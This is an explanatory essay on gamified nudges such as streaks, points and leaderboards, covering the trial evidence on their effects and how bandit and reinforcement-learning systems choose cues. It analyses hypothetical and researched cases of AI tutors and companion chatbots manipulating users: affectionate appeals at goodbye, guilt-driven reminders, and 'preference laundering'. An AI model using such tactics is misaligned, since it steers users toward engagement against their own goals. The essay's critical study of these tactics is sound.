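# Gamified nudges and AI manipulation of users

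## What gamified nudges are and what AI adds to them

A gamified nudge is a message or display that uses an element of games, such as points, a level or a count of consecutive days, to steer what someone does next. Language-learning apps, fitness trackers and online courses have used these nudges for years. AI tutors, general assistants and companion apps (chatbots that companies sell as a friend or partner) can use them too, and can write a new one each time for the person who will read it. Some nudges help people do what they set out to do, while others mostly keep them using the product. It is hard to tell which are which, partly because the same count of days can do both for the same person.

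### Nudges

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the word "nudge" its technical meaning in their 2008 book *Nudge*. People always choose in some setting, such as a menu that lists one dish first or a form with a box already ticked. Thaler and Sunstein call that setting the choice architecture. A nudge is any feature of it that predictably changes behaviour without removing options or significantly changing economic incentives. It must also be easy and cheap to avoid. In *Nudges Do Not Undermine Human Agency*, Sunstein (2016) counts reminders, warnings and default settings as nudges, but not taxes, subsidies or fines. He uses the example of a GPS, which gives directions to a place the driver has already chosen and doesn't penalize the driver for going another way.

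Sunstein argues that a nudge need not exploit a flaw in people's reasoning, although critics often assume it must. A reminder about a late bill makes up for inattention, and a GPS is useful even to someone with no biases. In an interview published by the World Economic Forum (2021), he said that good nudges make the chooser's life better and bad ones don't, so a streak counter can be a nudge without helping its user. In *Choice Architecture*, Thaler, Sunstein and Balz (2012) say a good nudge should leave people with better choices "as judged by themselves", and they list giving feedback among the tools for achieving this. Thaler and Sunstein added "make it fun" and personalized defaults in the 2021 edition of *Nudge*, so feedback, fun and personalization were all nudging tools before ChatGPT existed.

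*23 Ways to Nudge* (Caraban, Karapanos and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 71 papers on nudges in apps and devices. It classified the nudges by whether they prompt reflection or work on fast, automatic thinking, and by whether users can perceive what they are for and how they work. Of 74 examples, 39 openly prompted reflection, 19 worked openly on automatic thinking, and 16 worked on automatic thinking in ways users were likely to miss. These proportions shouldn't be applied to commercial products, because the review covered only research prototypes and excluded articles about techniques that companies use. The two properties are still useful for describing a cue before judging it.

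### Game elements and feedback cues

Gamification is usually defined as "the use of game design elements in non-game contexts", a definition that Sebastian Deterding and three co-authors proposed in 2011. In *From Game Design Elements to Gamefulness* (2012), Deterding wrote that he had grown more sceptical about what a "game design element" could be. Goals, rules and feedback are central to games, but they are also common elsewhere. If a time-tracking program lets people set themselves a goal, it is unclear whether that feature comes from games or from a century of management advice. Deterding had no clear answer, and there may not be one.

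The study of influence is concerned with how game elements affect behaviour, and the research literature largely agrees that this is their purpose. *Gamification is not just fun*, a study of gamified learning, describes them as mainly a way to shape behaviour and experience, with entertainment secondary. A feedback cue is any signal a system gives users about what they have done or might do next, such as a score, a reminder or praise. It becomes a gamified nudge when it uses a game element to steer the next action. *Preferences of women with a vulnerable health status towards nudging*, which considers an app to help women prepare for pregnancy, classes saving up points and earning rewards as a nudge because it makes preparing more fun and so makes it easier to start. It adds that giving more and more points for log-in streaks may raise daily use.

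Streaks are an awkward fit, though. A streak is a count of consecutive days or actions that returns to zero when the user misses one. It passes Sunstein's test because nothing material changes hands when it resets, but it may no longer be easy to avoid after three hundred days. Horne (2026), in *I replaced Duolingo with Gemini, and it's (almost) the perfect alternative*, describes trying to leave the language app Duolingo for Google's chatbot, and calls his long streak "somewhere between an achievement and a hostage situation". He had almost nothing to lose by quitting on the first day, but the app's counter gave him more to lose with every lesson.

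### The Spanish tutor

The following case is invented, but nothing in it is exotic. A user wants to be able to hold a conversation in Spanish within six months, and practises most evenings with an AI tutor. The tutor sends three kinds of feedback cue:

- **Cue A** is an accurate progress report: "18 of 20 past-tense verbs correct."
- **Cue B** is a streak counter, with a warning in the evening that the streak is about to be lost.
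- **Cue C** comes when the user says goodbye. It is an affectionate message, with the promise of a new "friendship level" if the user stays a little longer.

Cue A is hardly a game, and a schoolteacher could write the same line at the bottom of a test. It is the closest of the three to a GPS reading because it shows the user their position. But getting eighteen verbs right doesn't show that the user can hold a conversation, and a user who gets a verb score every evening may well end up practising verbs rather than conversation.

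Cue B is also accurate, since the streak will reset to zero at midnight. In Caraban and colleagues' terms, it combines a just-in-time prompt with an appeal to loss, and it does so openly. Users' accounts of such cues differ. Siddiqui (2026), in *I love Duolingo, but its XP Boosts are driving me mad*, credits daily streaks with helping him build a learning habit. He objects to a different element, a chest that opens at the end of a lesson and offers triple points for the next ten minutes, just when he has done enough for the day. *When Gamification Spoils Your Learning* (2022), a case study of Duolingo users, reports harsher views. Some users accused the company of using "dark nudges" to drive traffic without much care for learning, which is close to accusing it of using a dark pattern (an interface design that steers users in the provider's interest and against their own). Most of those complaints,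 however, were about leagues and leaderboards. Neither source can show how typical these experiences are, but together they make it hard to judge every gamified element in an app the same way.

Cue C may be the easy case. The friendship level doesn't measure the user's Spanish, and the message arrives just after the user has said they're stopping. But the user can still close the app, may enjoy the warmth, and will spend any extra ten minutes speaking Spanish, which is what they came for. Measured only by minutes practised, cue C could do better than cue A.

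### What users do and what they want

Suppose the streak warning gets the user to open the tutor when they are tired. This changes the user's behaviour but may leave their goal the same. Suppose that four months later the user would be upset to lose a 120-day streak and no longer cares much about ever having a conversation in Spanish. That is a preference shift, a change in what the user wants. The company's engagement figures (sessions, minutes, return visits) could look the same in both cases.

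Some evidence suggests that talking to a chatbot can change people's values as well as their actions. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which short conversations shifted participants' moral judgements in the direction the chatbot argued for, and the shift was still present 14 days later. The experiment tested moral arguments rather than gamified cues such as friendship levels, so it is still unclear whether a tutor's cues can also change values.

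The standard of better choices "as judged by themselves" is harder to apply when a cue changes the user's goals as well as their behaviour, because the user then judges the result partly by goals the cue helped to form. The user with the 120-day streak might sincerely report being delighted with the tutor. Sunstein grants that default rules can help to shape preferences and values, but he doesn't take this as a reason to distrust nudges in general. He has a point, because a good Spanish teacher also changes what students want, and someone who signed up to learn to order food on holiday may come away wanting to read Lorca.

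So a change in someone's preferences isn't objectionable in itself. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) locates the problem in shifts that are large or fast and that the system mainly drives, especially when they leave the person worse off. It proposes comparing how the person's preferences develop under the system's actual behaviour with how they would have developed under some baseline behaviour, which in some settings means minimal intervention. If preferences are represented as probabilities over actions or rankings, a standard statistical distance measures how far the two paths diverge at each moment, and adding up these distances over the whole period gives the total change the system has induced. A designer could then limit that total.

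The hard part is establishing a baseline, because nobody can observe how the same user would have turned out without the tutor. "Minimal intervention" is an odd baseline for a teaching product, since people use it in order to be changed. Where preferences can't be observed either, *Constructive Alignment* suggests comparing what people would do in a fixed decision context, which is useful even without the mathematics. A user who opens the tutor to avoid losing a streak reveals little about what he wants. His choice that same evening between a verb drill and a call with a Spanish speaker would reveal more if the streak counter were off.

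### What AI adds

A conventional badge system follows fixed rules. For example, every user who completes ten lessons gets a bronze badge and the same prewritten congratulations, regardless of when they finish. An AI tutor can instead tailor the nudge to the person, choose when to send it, continue it as a conversation, and sound as if it cares about the user.

The best field evidence on personalized nudges comes from a trial of energy use in Beijing dormitories. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior*, randomly assigned 233 students to different weekly messages over five weeks. One group received a plain text report of its electricity and hot-water use. Another received the report as an image. For a third group, a language model added suggestions based on each student's profile, recent consumption and earlier exchanges.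 Compared with the plain text group, the third group used 0.56 kilowatt-hours less electricity per room per day, a saving rate 18.3 percentage points higher. The effect on hot water was smaller and may be due to chance, and the image alone made no clear difference. The trial measured actual behaviour, which most studies of AI persuasion don't. But neither comparison group received any suggestions, so the trial can't show whether personalized advice works better than general advice.

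*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) tests that point more cleanly. Its 240 participants ranked three comparably good stocks, discussed them with an AI that argued for a ranking assigned in advance, and then ranked them again. For half the participants, the AI framed its arguments around their circumstances and values, while the recommendation and evidence stayed the same. With this personalization, reconsideration rose from 35.0% to 59.2%, and the odds of a larger move toward the AI's ranking roughly doubled. Participants noticed the personalization and felt more influenced, but they did not rate the AI as more correct, trustworthy or likeable, so a company that tracked only satisfaction scores would have missed the effect. Earlier results are mixed, and the paper cites studies in which political messages written for a reader's profile did no better than generic ones. Still,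 an AI tutor that knows someone is learning Spanish for a job or to talk with a grandmother in Seville can appeal to that reason, which a badge can't do.

Nudges were timed to people's behaviour before AI. The review by Caraban and colleagues includes a device that buzzes when its owner has sat still for too long. That device follows a rule, but a chatbot with a memory can adapt. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) lists what such systems can pick up from behaviour alone: the topics people pursue or avoid, the phrasings they accept, how long they stay and when they leave. Users also change in response, so after a few months both the tutor and the user are different. This makes the effect of "the cue" hard to measure, because there may be no single cue.

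Conversation matters because it lets an app respond when a user resists a nudge. A streak icon can't respond to a user who ignores it, but a chatbot can answer a user who says that dinner is ready by suggesting one quick dialogue about dinner.

Designers tried to make products seem to care before chatbots, too. One energy monitor in the same review is shaped like a caterpillar and twists as if in pain when someone leaves a device on standby. A tutor that remembers the user's bad week and writes that it enjoyed the evening is much more convincing. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) focuses on the moment when people try to leave, which is when cue C appears, as a point where emotionally expressive chatbots can shape behaviour. In the stock-ranking experiment, matching the AI's conversational style to the participant's personality had no reliable effect on decisions. That result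 offers little reassurance here, because the experiment tested matched style rather than expressed affection, and it measured how people ranked stocks rather than whether they ended a conversation.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), a position paper, gives the name "preference laundering" to a process in which a system's own objectives gradually become the user's preferences over long use. The system then appears to serve wishes that it produced. The paper describes this as a risk but doesn't measure it.

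The Spanish tutor could be doing that, or it could be a patient teacher with a slightly needy manner. Its logs would record that the user came back on Tuesday and stayed ten minutes after saying goodbye, which fits either description. Which of cues A, B and C help the user, which manipulate the user, and what evidence would show the difference?

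## How points, streaks and rewards change behaviour, and by how much

The Spanish tutor's verb score might bring the user back tomorrow by showing how well they are learning the verbs, while its streak counter might do so by giving them something to lose. Psychologists and marketing researchers have tested most common game elements, mainly in apps that follow fixed rules. Researchers have now run enough randomized trials in exercise and learning to estimate an average effect. The evidence is best for exercise, where the effect is fairly small, and smaller still when researchers compare a gamified app with a plain one that does the same job.

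### Progress feedback

Feedback on progress gives people information they would otherwise lack. With a step counter, someone who wants to walk 8,000 steps a day can tell at six in the evening whether they still need a walk. People can also see that their effort worked, which is a reason to repeat it. Cue A, the tutor's "18 of 20 past-tense verbs correct", is feedback of this kind.

Feedback on its own may do less than one would expect. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Gamification on Physical Activity* (Mazeas, Duclos and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier trial of activity trackers with and without cash. People who received only a Fitbit walked about 340 steps a day more than the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 100 fewer to 790 more. A confidence interval is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. This one includes zero, so the Fitbit alone may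 have had no effect. People who could also earn cash walked about 1,050 steps more. About 40% of the volunteers stopped using the Fitbit within six months.

Yu, Parry and colleagues (2025) are more positive in *Effectiveness of Mobile Health–Based Gamification Interventions for Improving Physical Activity*. They reviewed gamified programmes for people with heart disease and ranked feedback as the most important element, ahead of avatars. But they pooled only five trials, and every programme combined at least four elements. Five trials are too few to rank elements under the usual advice, which Mazeas and colleagues followed, to have at least ten studies for each variable tested.

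### Points and badges

A point is a small, immediate reward, whereas fitness or fluency takes months. A badge adds a threshold, and people try harder as they get near it. *How Gamification Affects Software Developers* (Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs, 2020) cites research finding that users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, changed their behaviour when they were close to earning a badge, then soon went back to their old habits.

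Targets people choose for themselves can work in much the same way. Moldon and colleagues followed about 1,600 programmers who had signed up for challenges to write code 100 days in a row. Many of those who reached day 100 stopped before day 105.

Mekler and colleagues (2017) tested game elements one at a time. They asked 273 people to write descriptive tags for images and gave each person points, levels, a leaderboard or no game element. All three elements increased the number of tags, and levels and the leaderboard increased it most. None of them clearly changed how much people enjoyed the task or how competent they felt. This result is a reason for caution when a company cites activity figures as evidence that users love a feature.

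### Streaks

Streaks are common in consumer apps. According to Scientific American's *Why Keeping a Streak Boosts Your Motivation*, marketing researchers Jackie Silverman and Alixandra Barasch documented 101 examples, including Snapchat, Wordle and Duolingo.

One common explanation for why streaks motivate people is loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one would enjoy an equal gain. It would explain why a long streak is harder to abandon than a new one, even though the user would still have everything they learned if the streak ended.

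Silverman and Barasch (2022), in *On or Off Track*, offer a somewhat different account, in which keeping the streak becomes a goal in itself, separate from whatever the person set out to do. They ran seven experiments with more than 4,000 participants. In one, described in INSEAD Knowledge's *Consumer Streaks Are Motivating*, everyone did four strength exercises, but the app told some people that it hadn't logged the fourth. Of those with an intact streak, 66.23% went on to another strength exercise rather than a different type, compared with 57.86% of those whose log showed a break, even though they knew they had done all four.

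Another experiment helps to separate the two explanations. Participants answered questions in Portuguese or Hawaiian in a language app. They were more likely to continue with Portuguese if the app highlighted an intact Portuguese streak, and less likely to continue if it highlighted a broken one than if it showed them nothing. Loss aversion can explain why people protect a streak, but not why a reminder of a broken one discourages them, because they have nothing left to protect. That result fits how people often do worse when they feel they have failed at something.

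Designers also decide what counts as a streak. UDaily's *How streaks motivate us* describes an experiment in which some participants could continue a streak by playing either of two games, while others had to stick to one. Even when people had played the same games, those whose streak counted as unbroken were much more motivated.

The effect was stronger when people blamed themselves for breaking the streak, and weaker when they had a chance to repair it. Almost half the participants were willing to do something unpleasant to save or repair a streak, such as watching an advert, which doesn't help anyone learn Portuguese. Silverman and Barasch advise companies not to draw attention to broken streaks and to let users repair them. This is kinder to users and also keeps them in the app, so a company could follow the advice for either reason.

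Requiring people to complete tasks in a row can motivate them even when they are working for money. Mehr and colleagues ran six studies for *The Motivating Power of Streaks*, with 4,493 people in total and analysis plans fixed in advance. People did more work when the pay rose with each consecutive task than when every task paid a larger flat rate. They worked more because they had to complete the tasks in a row, not because the pay rose.

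Most of Silverman and Barasch's experiments simulated an app, but Moldon and colleagues studied a real platform, the code-sharing site GitHub. They reconstructed the daily activity of 433,138 developers before and after GitHub removed its streak counters without warning on 19 May 2016. The counters had appeared on developers' profiles and showed their current and longest streaks of daily contributions. Among streaks of at least 14 days, 4.4% of those begun in early 2016 lasted more than 100 days, compared with 2.0% of those begun in early 2017.

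Most developers were unaffected. The average streak lasted a little over two days both before and after the removal, because few people ever had a streak worth protecting. Developers who were already past 200 days didn't stop straight away either, perhaps because daily coding had become a habit. Developers in China also carried on much as before.

On streaks of at least 60 days, developers made just one contribution on 36% of days before the change and on 32% afterwards. Towards the end of a long streak, the figure fell from over 40% to about 36%. One contribution is the least that keeps a streak going, so developers probably made some of them only because of the counter. Moldon and colleagues suspect that this work wasn't very productive, though they didn't measure the quality of the code.

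Among developers with a streak of at least 20 days, the weekend share of contributions also fell, but only slightly, from 24.3% to 24.0%.

Nobody randomized GitHub's users, so something else could have changed at the same time. Moldon and colleagues checked their weekend result by treating other weeks of 2016 as the removal date. No earlier week showed as large a drop as the real date, but some weeks in September and October came close, which makes the weekend finding rather shaky. The decline in long streaks is more convincing, especially as it agrees with the experiments.

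### Leaderboards

A leaderboard works through social comparison, because people can see how others are doing and most would rather not be last. The closest thing to a long-term test of this in a health programme is *Effect of Behaviorally Designed Gamification With Social Incentives on Lifestyle Modification*, a one-year trial in adults with type 2 diabetes and overweight or obesity. It compared a control group with three gamified programmes, one encouraging competition, one social support and one collaboration between strangers.

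Competition increased physical activity for all twelve months. Support also increased it, but activity in that group declined in the second half of the year. Collaboration between strangers had no clear effect. Patients with diabetes are likely to care most about weight and HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar. Both improved in all the groups, but none of the three programmes did better than the control group on either.

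GitHub's streak counters were public, so they also let developers compare themselves with people they knew. Before GitHub removed them, 25.3% of developers who had managed a streak of at least 32 days had a mutual contact who had done the same. A year later the figure was 11.2%. Some of that fall happened because long streaks had become rarer. Moldon and colleagues also used a measure of clustering that accounts for the number of streaks. It fell by about half for streaks of 32 days or more but hardly changed for streaks of eight days or more. Developers seem to have influenced each other's long streaks, but perhaps not the short ones.

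### Variable rewards

In the mid-20th century, B. F. Skinner and his colleagues studied animals that pressed a lever or pecked a key for food. When the food came after an unpredictable number of presses, the animals responded fast and steadily, and kept going long after the food stopped. Slot machines pay out on this kind of schedule, and so do loot boxes, the bundles of randomly chosen items in video games.

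Uncertainty can also motivate people. Shen, Fishbach and Hsee (2015), in *The Motivating-Uncertainty Effect*, offered participants money to drink a large amount of water in two minutes. When the reward was a guaranteed $2, 43% finished. When it was either $1 or $2, 70% finished, although this reward was worth less on average. The effect appeared only when people focused on pursuing the reward rather than on the reward itself. So a user who thought about it beforehand might well turn down the scheme that would get the most effort out of them.

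Researchers know less about variable rewards in apps that people use for their own goals. Mazeas and colleagues list badges, teams, levels, points and leaderboards as the game elements that exercise trials use most, and none of these has to be unpredictable. None of the trials tests anything like an AI tutor that gives its warmest praise at irregular moments. Such praise would look quite like a variable reward schedule, even if nobody had designed it that way.

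### When rewards weaken interest

Rewards can also make people less interested in the activity itself. Lepper, Greene and Nisbett showed this in 1973 with nursery-school children who liked drawing with felt-tip pens. The researchers promised some children a certificate for drawing, gave others the same certificate as a surprise, and gave the rest nothing. A week or two later, with no certificates on offer, the children who had been promised one spent about half as much of their free time drawing as the others did.

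The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed self-determination theory, which explains this through three needs: autonomy, competence and relatedness (a sense of connection with other people). If a reward feels controlling, it threatens autonomy, and the child starts to think of drawing as something to do for certificates. But a reward that shows the child they are good at drawing supports competence and may increase interest.

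Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) pooled 128 experiments and found that when people expected a tangible reward, they later spent less of their free time on the activity. The effect sizes ran from about −0.28 to −0.40, depending on what people had to do to earn the reward, on a scale where 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as moderate. Praise and other positive feedback increased the time people spent, with an effect size of about 0.33, though they worked better on college students than on children.

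Judy Cameron and David Pierce concluded in 1994, from 96 experiments, that rewards do little harm overall to people's interest in a task. In 2001, with Katherine Banko, they argued that the harm occurs mainly when people already find a task interesting, expect a tangible reward, and can earn it without doing the task especially well. They found that rewards increased interest in dull tasks. Deci and his co-authors considered that finding irrelevant, because people have little interest in dull tasks to lose. Despite the 2001 paper's subtitle, *The Myth Continues*, both sides accept that a promised prize can reduce people's interest in something they enjoy.

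Points and badges are hard to place in this argument because users expect them, like the promised certificate, but they can also carry information about skill, as praise does. Mekler and colleagues found no loss of motivation, though only over a single short task. *A Meta-Analysis of Gamification's Impact on Student Motivation in K-12 Education* found that gamification increased school pupils' motivation, with an average effect size of 0.654, but results varied widely between studies. Salami, Papastylianou and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for YuLife, an insurer with its own wellness app, are enthusiastic about gamification in *Is Gamification the New Panacea for Health Behavioral Changes?*, but they warn that relying too much on external rewards can reduce intrinsic motivation.

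If either side of the older dispute is right, the Spanish tutor should be most careful about giving points for things its user already enjoys, such as reading a novel in Spanish, because those points might do harm. Points for verb drills are probably harmless.

### How large the effects are in exercise trials

Trials of gamified exercise measure steps, minutes of activity or energy used, so reviewers have to put the results on a common scale. They usually use Hedges' g:

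g = J × (average of gamified group − average of control group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much individuals differ from one another, and J is a correction for small samples that is slightly below 1. Suppose someone picks one person at random from each group. If gamification has no effect, the person from the gamified group will be more active half the time. If activity follows a bell curve in both groups, that rises to about 62% with a g of 0.42 and about 54% with a g of 0.15.

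Mazeas and colleagues found 16 trials with 2,407 participants that they could pool. Their main result, a g of 0.42 with an interval from 0.14 to 0.69, comes from 14 of those trials, because they dropped two with serious design problems. The effect varied a lot with the control group. It was 0.58 compared with people who got no programme, such as those on a waiting list, and 0.23 compared with people who got an activity programme without game elements. The 0.23 is the better guide to what the game elements add, and Mazeas and colleagues rated the evidence for it as high quality and the evidence for the 0.42 as low. An average of 14 weeks after the programmes ended, the effect was 0.15.

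Another problem is that small trials with disappointing results often go unpublished, which makes the published average too high. Mazeas and colleagues used a method that fills in trials that seem to be missing, based on how lopsided the published results are. It added three trials, and the effect fell to 0.24, with an interval from −0.24 to 0.73. A different test found no sign of missing trials, so the correction may be too large. But when the team left out every trial with a high or unclear risk of bias, the interval again included zero. One team member was also affiliated with Kiplin, a French company that sells gamified activity programmes, although the team registered its plan in advance and reported these unfavourable checks in full.

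Nishi and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of digital health applications with or without gamification on physical activity*, drew on far more data, from 36 trials with 10,079 people. All the trials compared gamified apps with interventions that had no game elements. Gamification added 489 steps a day (interval 64 to 914), or about five minutes' walking, which they call trivial. Body weight fell by an extra 0.70 kg. They still recommend that people who want an exercise or weight-loss app consider a gamified one, which seems reasonable if the game elements cost nothing and do no harm.

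Results for children are weaker. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of Gamification Interventions to Improve Physical Activity and Sedentary Behavior*, pooled 16 trials with 7,472 children and adolescents. Moderate-to-vigorous activity rose, with an effect size of 0.15 and a confidence interval that barely excluded zero. Daily steps and sitting time did not clearly change. The researchers conclude that gamification "effectively increased" activity, although they class effects below 0.2 as negligible.

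For people with heart disease, Yu and colleagues found an effect of 0.32 straight after the programmes and 0.20 about two and a half months later. They also report prediction intervals, which show where the effect of the next similar programme is likely to fall. A confidence interval shows only how precisely a review has estimated the average effect. The average gain was 697 steps a day, with a confidence interval well above zero, but the prediction interval runs from 121 fewer steps to 1,515 more. A new programme will therefore probably help, but it may not.

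Some newer trials isolate the game elements better. In *A Gamified Mobile Health Intervention to Promote Physical Activity*, an eight-week trial with college students, both groups had the same app, wearable device and activity goals, but only one had the game elements. That group was more active and stuck to the programme better. By contrast, *Effect of a Digital Health Physical Activity Program Integrating Gamification* (Mazéas, Chalabaev and colleagues, 2025) compared usual care with a gamified programme for people with obesity, so it can't show how much of any benefit is due to the game.

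### How large the effects are in learning

Reviews of gamified learning tend to report larger effects. *The Gamification of Learning* (Sailer and Homner, 2020) found average effects of 0.49 on what students learned, 0.36 on their motivation and 0.25 on their behaviour. *Gamification in asynchronous online learning* (Treve, 2026) found an effect of 0.41 on achievement in online courses that students take in their own time. Courses built around a story did better than those with points, badges or leaderboards. Treve also found repeated signs of publication bias, but judged that the overall result held despite it.

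The largest of these estimates, from *Do games work?*, is also the easiest to doubt. The paper pooled ten studies that used games to teach clinical reasoning to 931 medical and health students, and found an average effect of 1.1. The effect was 2.45 in the smallest study, which had 35 students, and 0.43 in the largest, which had 168. Small studies can have bigger effects for good reasons, such as more attentive teaching, but we would also expect this pattern if small studies were published mainly when their results were striking.

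A step counter measures something close to what the walker wants. Most learning studies measure test scores, and a higher score, like the Spanish tutor's verb score, may not mean that the learner converses better.

### The dispute over nudges in general

Researchers who study nudges in general have argued much more publicly about missing studies. Mertens and colleagues (2022) pooled more than 200 publications, with over two million participants in total, on defaults, reminders, labels and other changes to how choices are presented. The average effect was 0.43, almost the same as the main figure for gamified exercise. They noticed signs of publication bias but still concluded that nudges work.

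Maier and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in a short reply, *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. Their method combines many statistical models, including some in which journals are more likely to publish significant results, and gives more weight to the models that fit the data better. The average effect dropped to 0.04, with an interval from 0 to 0.14. The title sounds more conclusive than the analysis is, because an average over such different nudges is weak evidence about any one of them. Maier and colleagues accept that some nudges probably work, and their evidence was inconclusive for those that change the structure of a choice, such as defaults.

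DellaVigna and Linos (2022) avoided most of the problem by using trials that nobody had selected for publication. Two large "nudge units" in the United States, which test nudges for government agencies, gave them the records of all 126 of their trials, covering 23 million people. On average the nudges increased the behaviour in question by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in a set of trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of that gap to selective publication combined with small samples. Most of the rest comes from differences in the nudges themselves.

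Of these three results, the government one seems the most trustworthy, and it suggests that ordinary nudges have a real but small effect. Gamification research looks more like the academic nudge studies. Many of its trials are small, and Mazeas and colleagues calculated that the typical trial had only a 63% chance of detecting the average effect. The true effects of points and badges may well be noticeably smaller than the published ones.

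Small effects can still matter to a company. If an app has ten million users, a cue that brings back an extra 1.4% of them on a given day brings back 140,000 people. A company with a large app can also run trials of that size whenever it likes, and the best evidence on streaks is probably in company records that outside researchers never see.

### What the trials leave unmeasured

*Gamification Elements in Physical Activity Interventions* (Li, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 53 randomized trials that together measured user retention, behaviour change, psychological effects and health. However, the pooled exercise results described above are for steps, minutes of activity and body measurements, not for what people wanted or enjoyed.

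This makes it hard to know whether anyone's preferences changed. Someone who still walks more three months after a programme ends may have come to like walking, or may just have kept the habit. Silverman and Barasch come closest to showing a change in preferences, since their participants began to care about the streak for its own sake. But their experiments were too short to show whether a streak can eventually displace the goal it was meant to serve, which is part of what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture.

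Users' approval is almost as hard to judge. In Silverman and Barasch's studies, people with an intact logged streak felt a greater sense of accomplishment and were more likely to recommend the app to a friend. This suggests some approval, but these people were in the middle of a streak, and they might no longer approve if they were told how it was influencing them. Moldon and colleagues had activity records rather than interviews, so they can't say whether the developers who stopped coding every day missed the streak counter or were glad it was gone.

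The trials also provide little evidence about which users are harmed. ABC News' *Nutrition apps can help build healthy habits* (2026) covers apps such as MyFitnessPal and Noom, which use badges, streaks and reminders to keep people logging their meals. Isabella Anderberg, a psychologist at Flinders University in Australia, said that calorie tracking can reinforce behaviour associated with disordered eating and body dysmorphia. She thinks people who already believe that thinner is better are the most likely to misuse the apps. Tracking can become an obsession for them, and missing a daily goal makes them feel worse. She also said that health professionals find the apps useful for planning meals with patients who have diabetes or heart disease.

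Courtney Simpson, who directs an eating-disorder service in Seattle, said some apps encourage calorie goals that are far too low for any adult. The game features then keep people returning to a goal they can't healthily meet, and the shame of failing may contribute to binge eating. She doesn't object to gamification itself: "It's about what it is promoting."

Neither psychologist says how many users come to harm, so their warnings can't be compared precisely with the trial results. But they do show how an average could mislead. Nishi and colleagues count weight loss as an improvement, and for most people in weight-loss trials it is. If a user with an eating disorder lost the same 0.70 kg to protect a logging streak, that would also count as an improvement.

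Sometimes the same person experiences both good and bad effects. Angela Drury, an English professor in Georgia, has used nutrition apps for more than ten years and told the reporter that they help her keep to her fitness goals. She gets a small boost from a badge for logging her meals several days in a row. But she said that when an app notified her that she hadn't entered her lunch, "it felt like it was scolding me."

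## How an AI system learns which cue to send

A company can use streaks without knowing why they work. It can send different cues to different users, record who comes back, and let software favour the cues that bring the most users back. Notification services and video feeds have worked this way for years, and some companies now train chatbots on users' reactions too. The software raises whatever number its designers chose, so the result depends mostly on what that number measures and over how long a period.

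### The learning loop

The system collects information about a user and picks one of the available cues. It then records a reward, a number representing how good the outcome was, and adjusts itself so that cues with higher rewards become more likely next time.

*Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (Ocejo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for managing LinkedIn's notifications. It can send the next notification to a person's phone, show it only as a badge on the app icon, or send nothing. Its inputs include how many notifications the person has had in recent hours, how long ago they last visited and how often they usually visit. The reward it learns from combines predicted clicks, actual visits before the next decision, and a penalty for sending too many notifications.

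Well before ChatGPT, GSN Games measured how often, how quickly and how forcefully players pressed the screen, according to MIT Technology Review's *Technology and Persuasion*. The company used these measurements to predict when a player was about to lose interest, and suggested another game before that happened.

For the Spanish tutor, the information might be the length of the streak, the time of day, recent verb scores and a remark about a long day at work. The system could send cue A (the progress report), cue B (the streak warning), cue C (the affectionate appeal to stay) or nothing. The easiest reward to record is whether the user opens the app the next day. The user's goal is to be able to hold a conversation, but the system can't learn from progress toward that goal unless someone finds a way to measure it.

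### Duolingo's bandit

A bandit algorithm, named after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine, is one of the simplest methods for learning which cue to send. Duolingo explains its own version by describing a room full of slot machines, some of which pay out more often than others. A gambler with a bag of tokens has to try many machines to find the good ones, but every token spent on a bad machine is a loss.

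In symbols, let Q(a) be the average reward that cue a has earned so far. The reward r is 1 if the user comes back and 0 if not. After the system sends the cue for the nth time, it updates the average:

new Q(a) = old Q(a) + (r − old Q(a)) ÷ n

If nine progress reports brought the user back six times, their average, Q(A), is 0.67. If the user ignores the tenth, it falls to 0.60. The system usually sends the cue with the highest average, but it occasionally sends others so that a few chance failures don't permanently rule out a good cue. A contextual bandit also uses information such as the time and the user's history, so it can learn that a streak warning works better at 9 p.m. on someone with a long streak than at breakfast on a beginner.

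Kevin Yancey and Burr Settles described Duolingo's system in their 2020 paper, *A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications*. The cues were prewritten reminders, and the reward was a completed lesson. Duolingo later released the data behind the paper, which covers about 200 million reminders over five weeks and shows whether each learner responded within two hours.

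An ordinary bandit algorithm would have estimated the effects of many of these reminders incorrectly. Some reminders make sense only for certain learners, such as those who have bet on keeping their streak. Learners with very long streaks will probably do a lesson whatever message they get, so a reminder sent only to them looks more effective than it is. Duolingo therefore compared each reminder with others sent to the same type of learner.

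Reminders also lose their effect when people see them too often, whereas a standard bandit finds the best option and repeats it. Duolingo's answer was to lower a reminder's score just after a learner had seen it and let the score recover:

score today = s − p × (½)^(d/h)

The reminder's usual score is s, and d is the number of days since the learner last saw it. The penalty for showing it again too soon starts at p and halves every h days. Duolingo based this decay on its model of how learners forget words. The system then picks a reminder at random, with higher-scoring reminders more likely to be picked.

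Yancey and Settles reported 0.5% more daily active users and a 2% improvement in keeping new users. A completed lesson is a better reward than a click, since people downloaded the app for the lessons. But the reward depends only on whether the user completes a lesson, not why. Duolingo jokes in a post that most people have swiped away one of its reminders and "probably felt a bit guilty". If a reminder gets people to do lessons by making them feel guilty, the bandit will send it more often.

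### Systems that plan ahead and write their own messages

A plain bandit assumes that tonight's cue has no effect on what kind of user comes back tomorrow. Reinforcement learning drops that assumption. It treats the user's situation as a state that each cue can alter, and looks for the sequence of cues with the highest total reward:

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Today's reward is r₁, tomorrow's is r₂, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. When γ is 0 only today's reward counts, and when it is near 1 a visit next month counts almost as much as one today.

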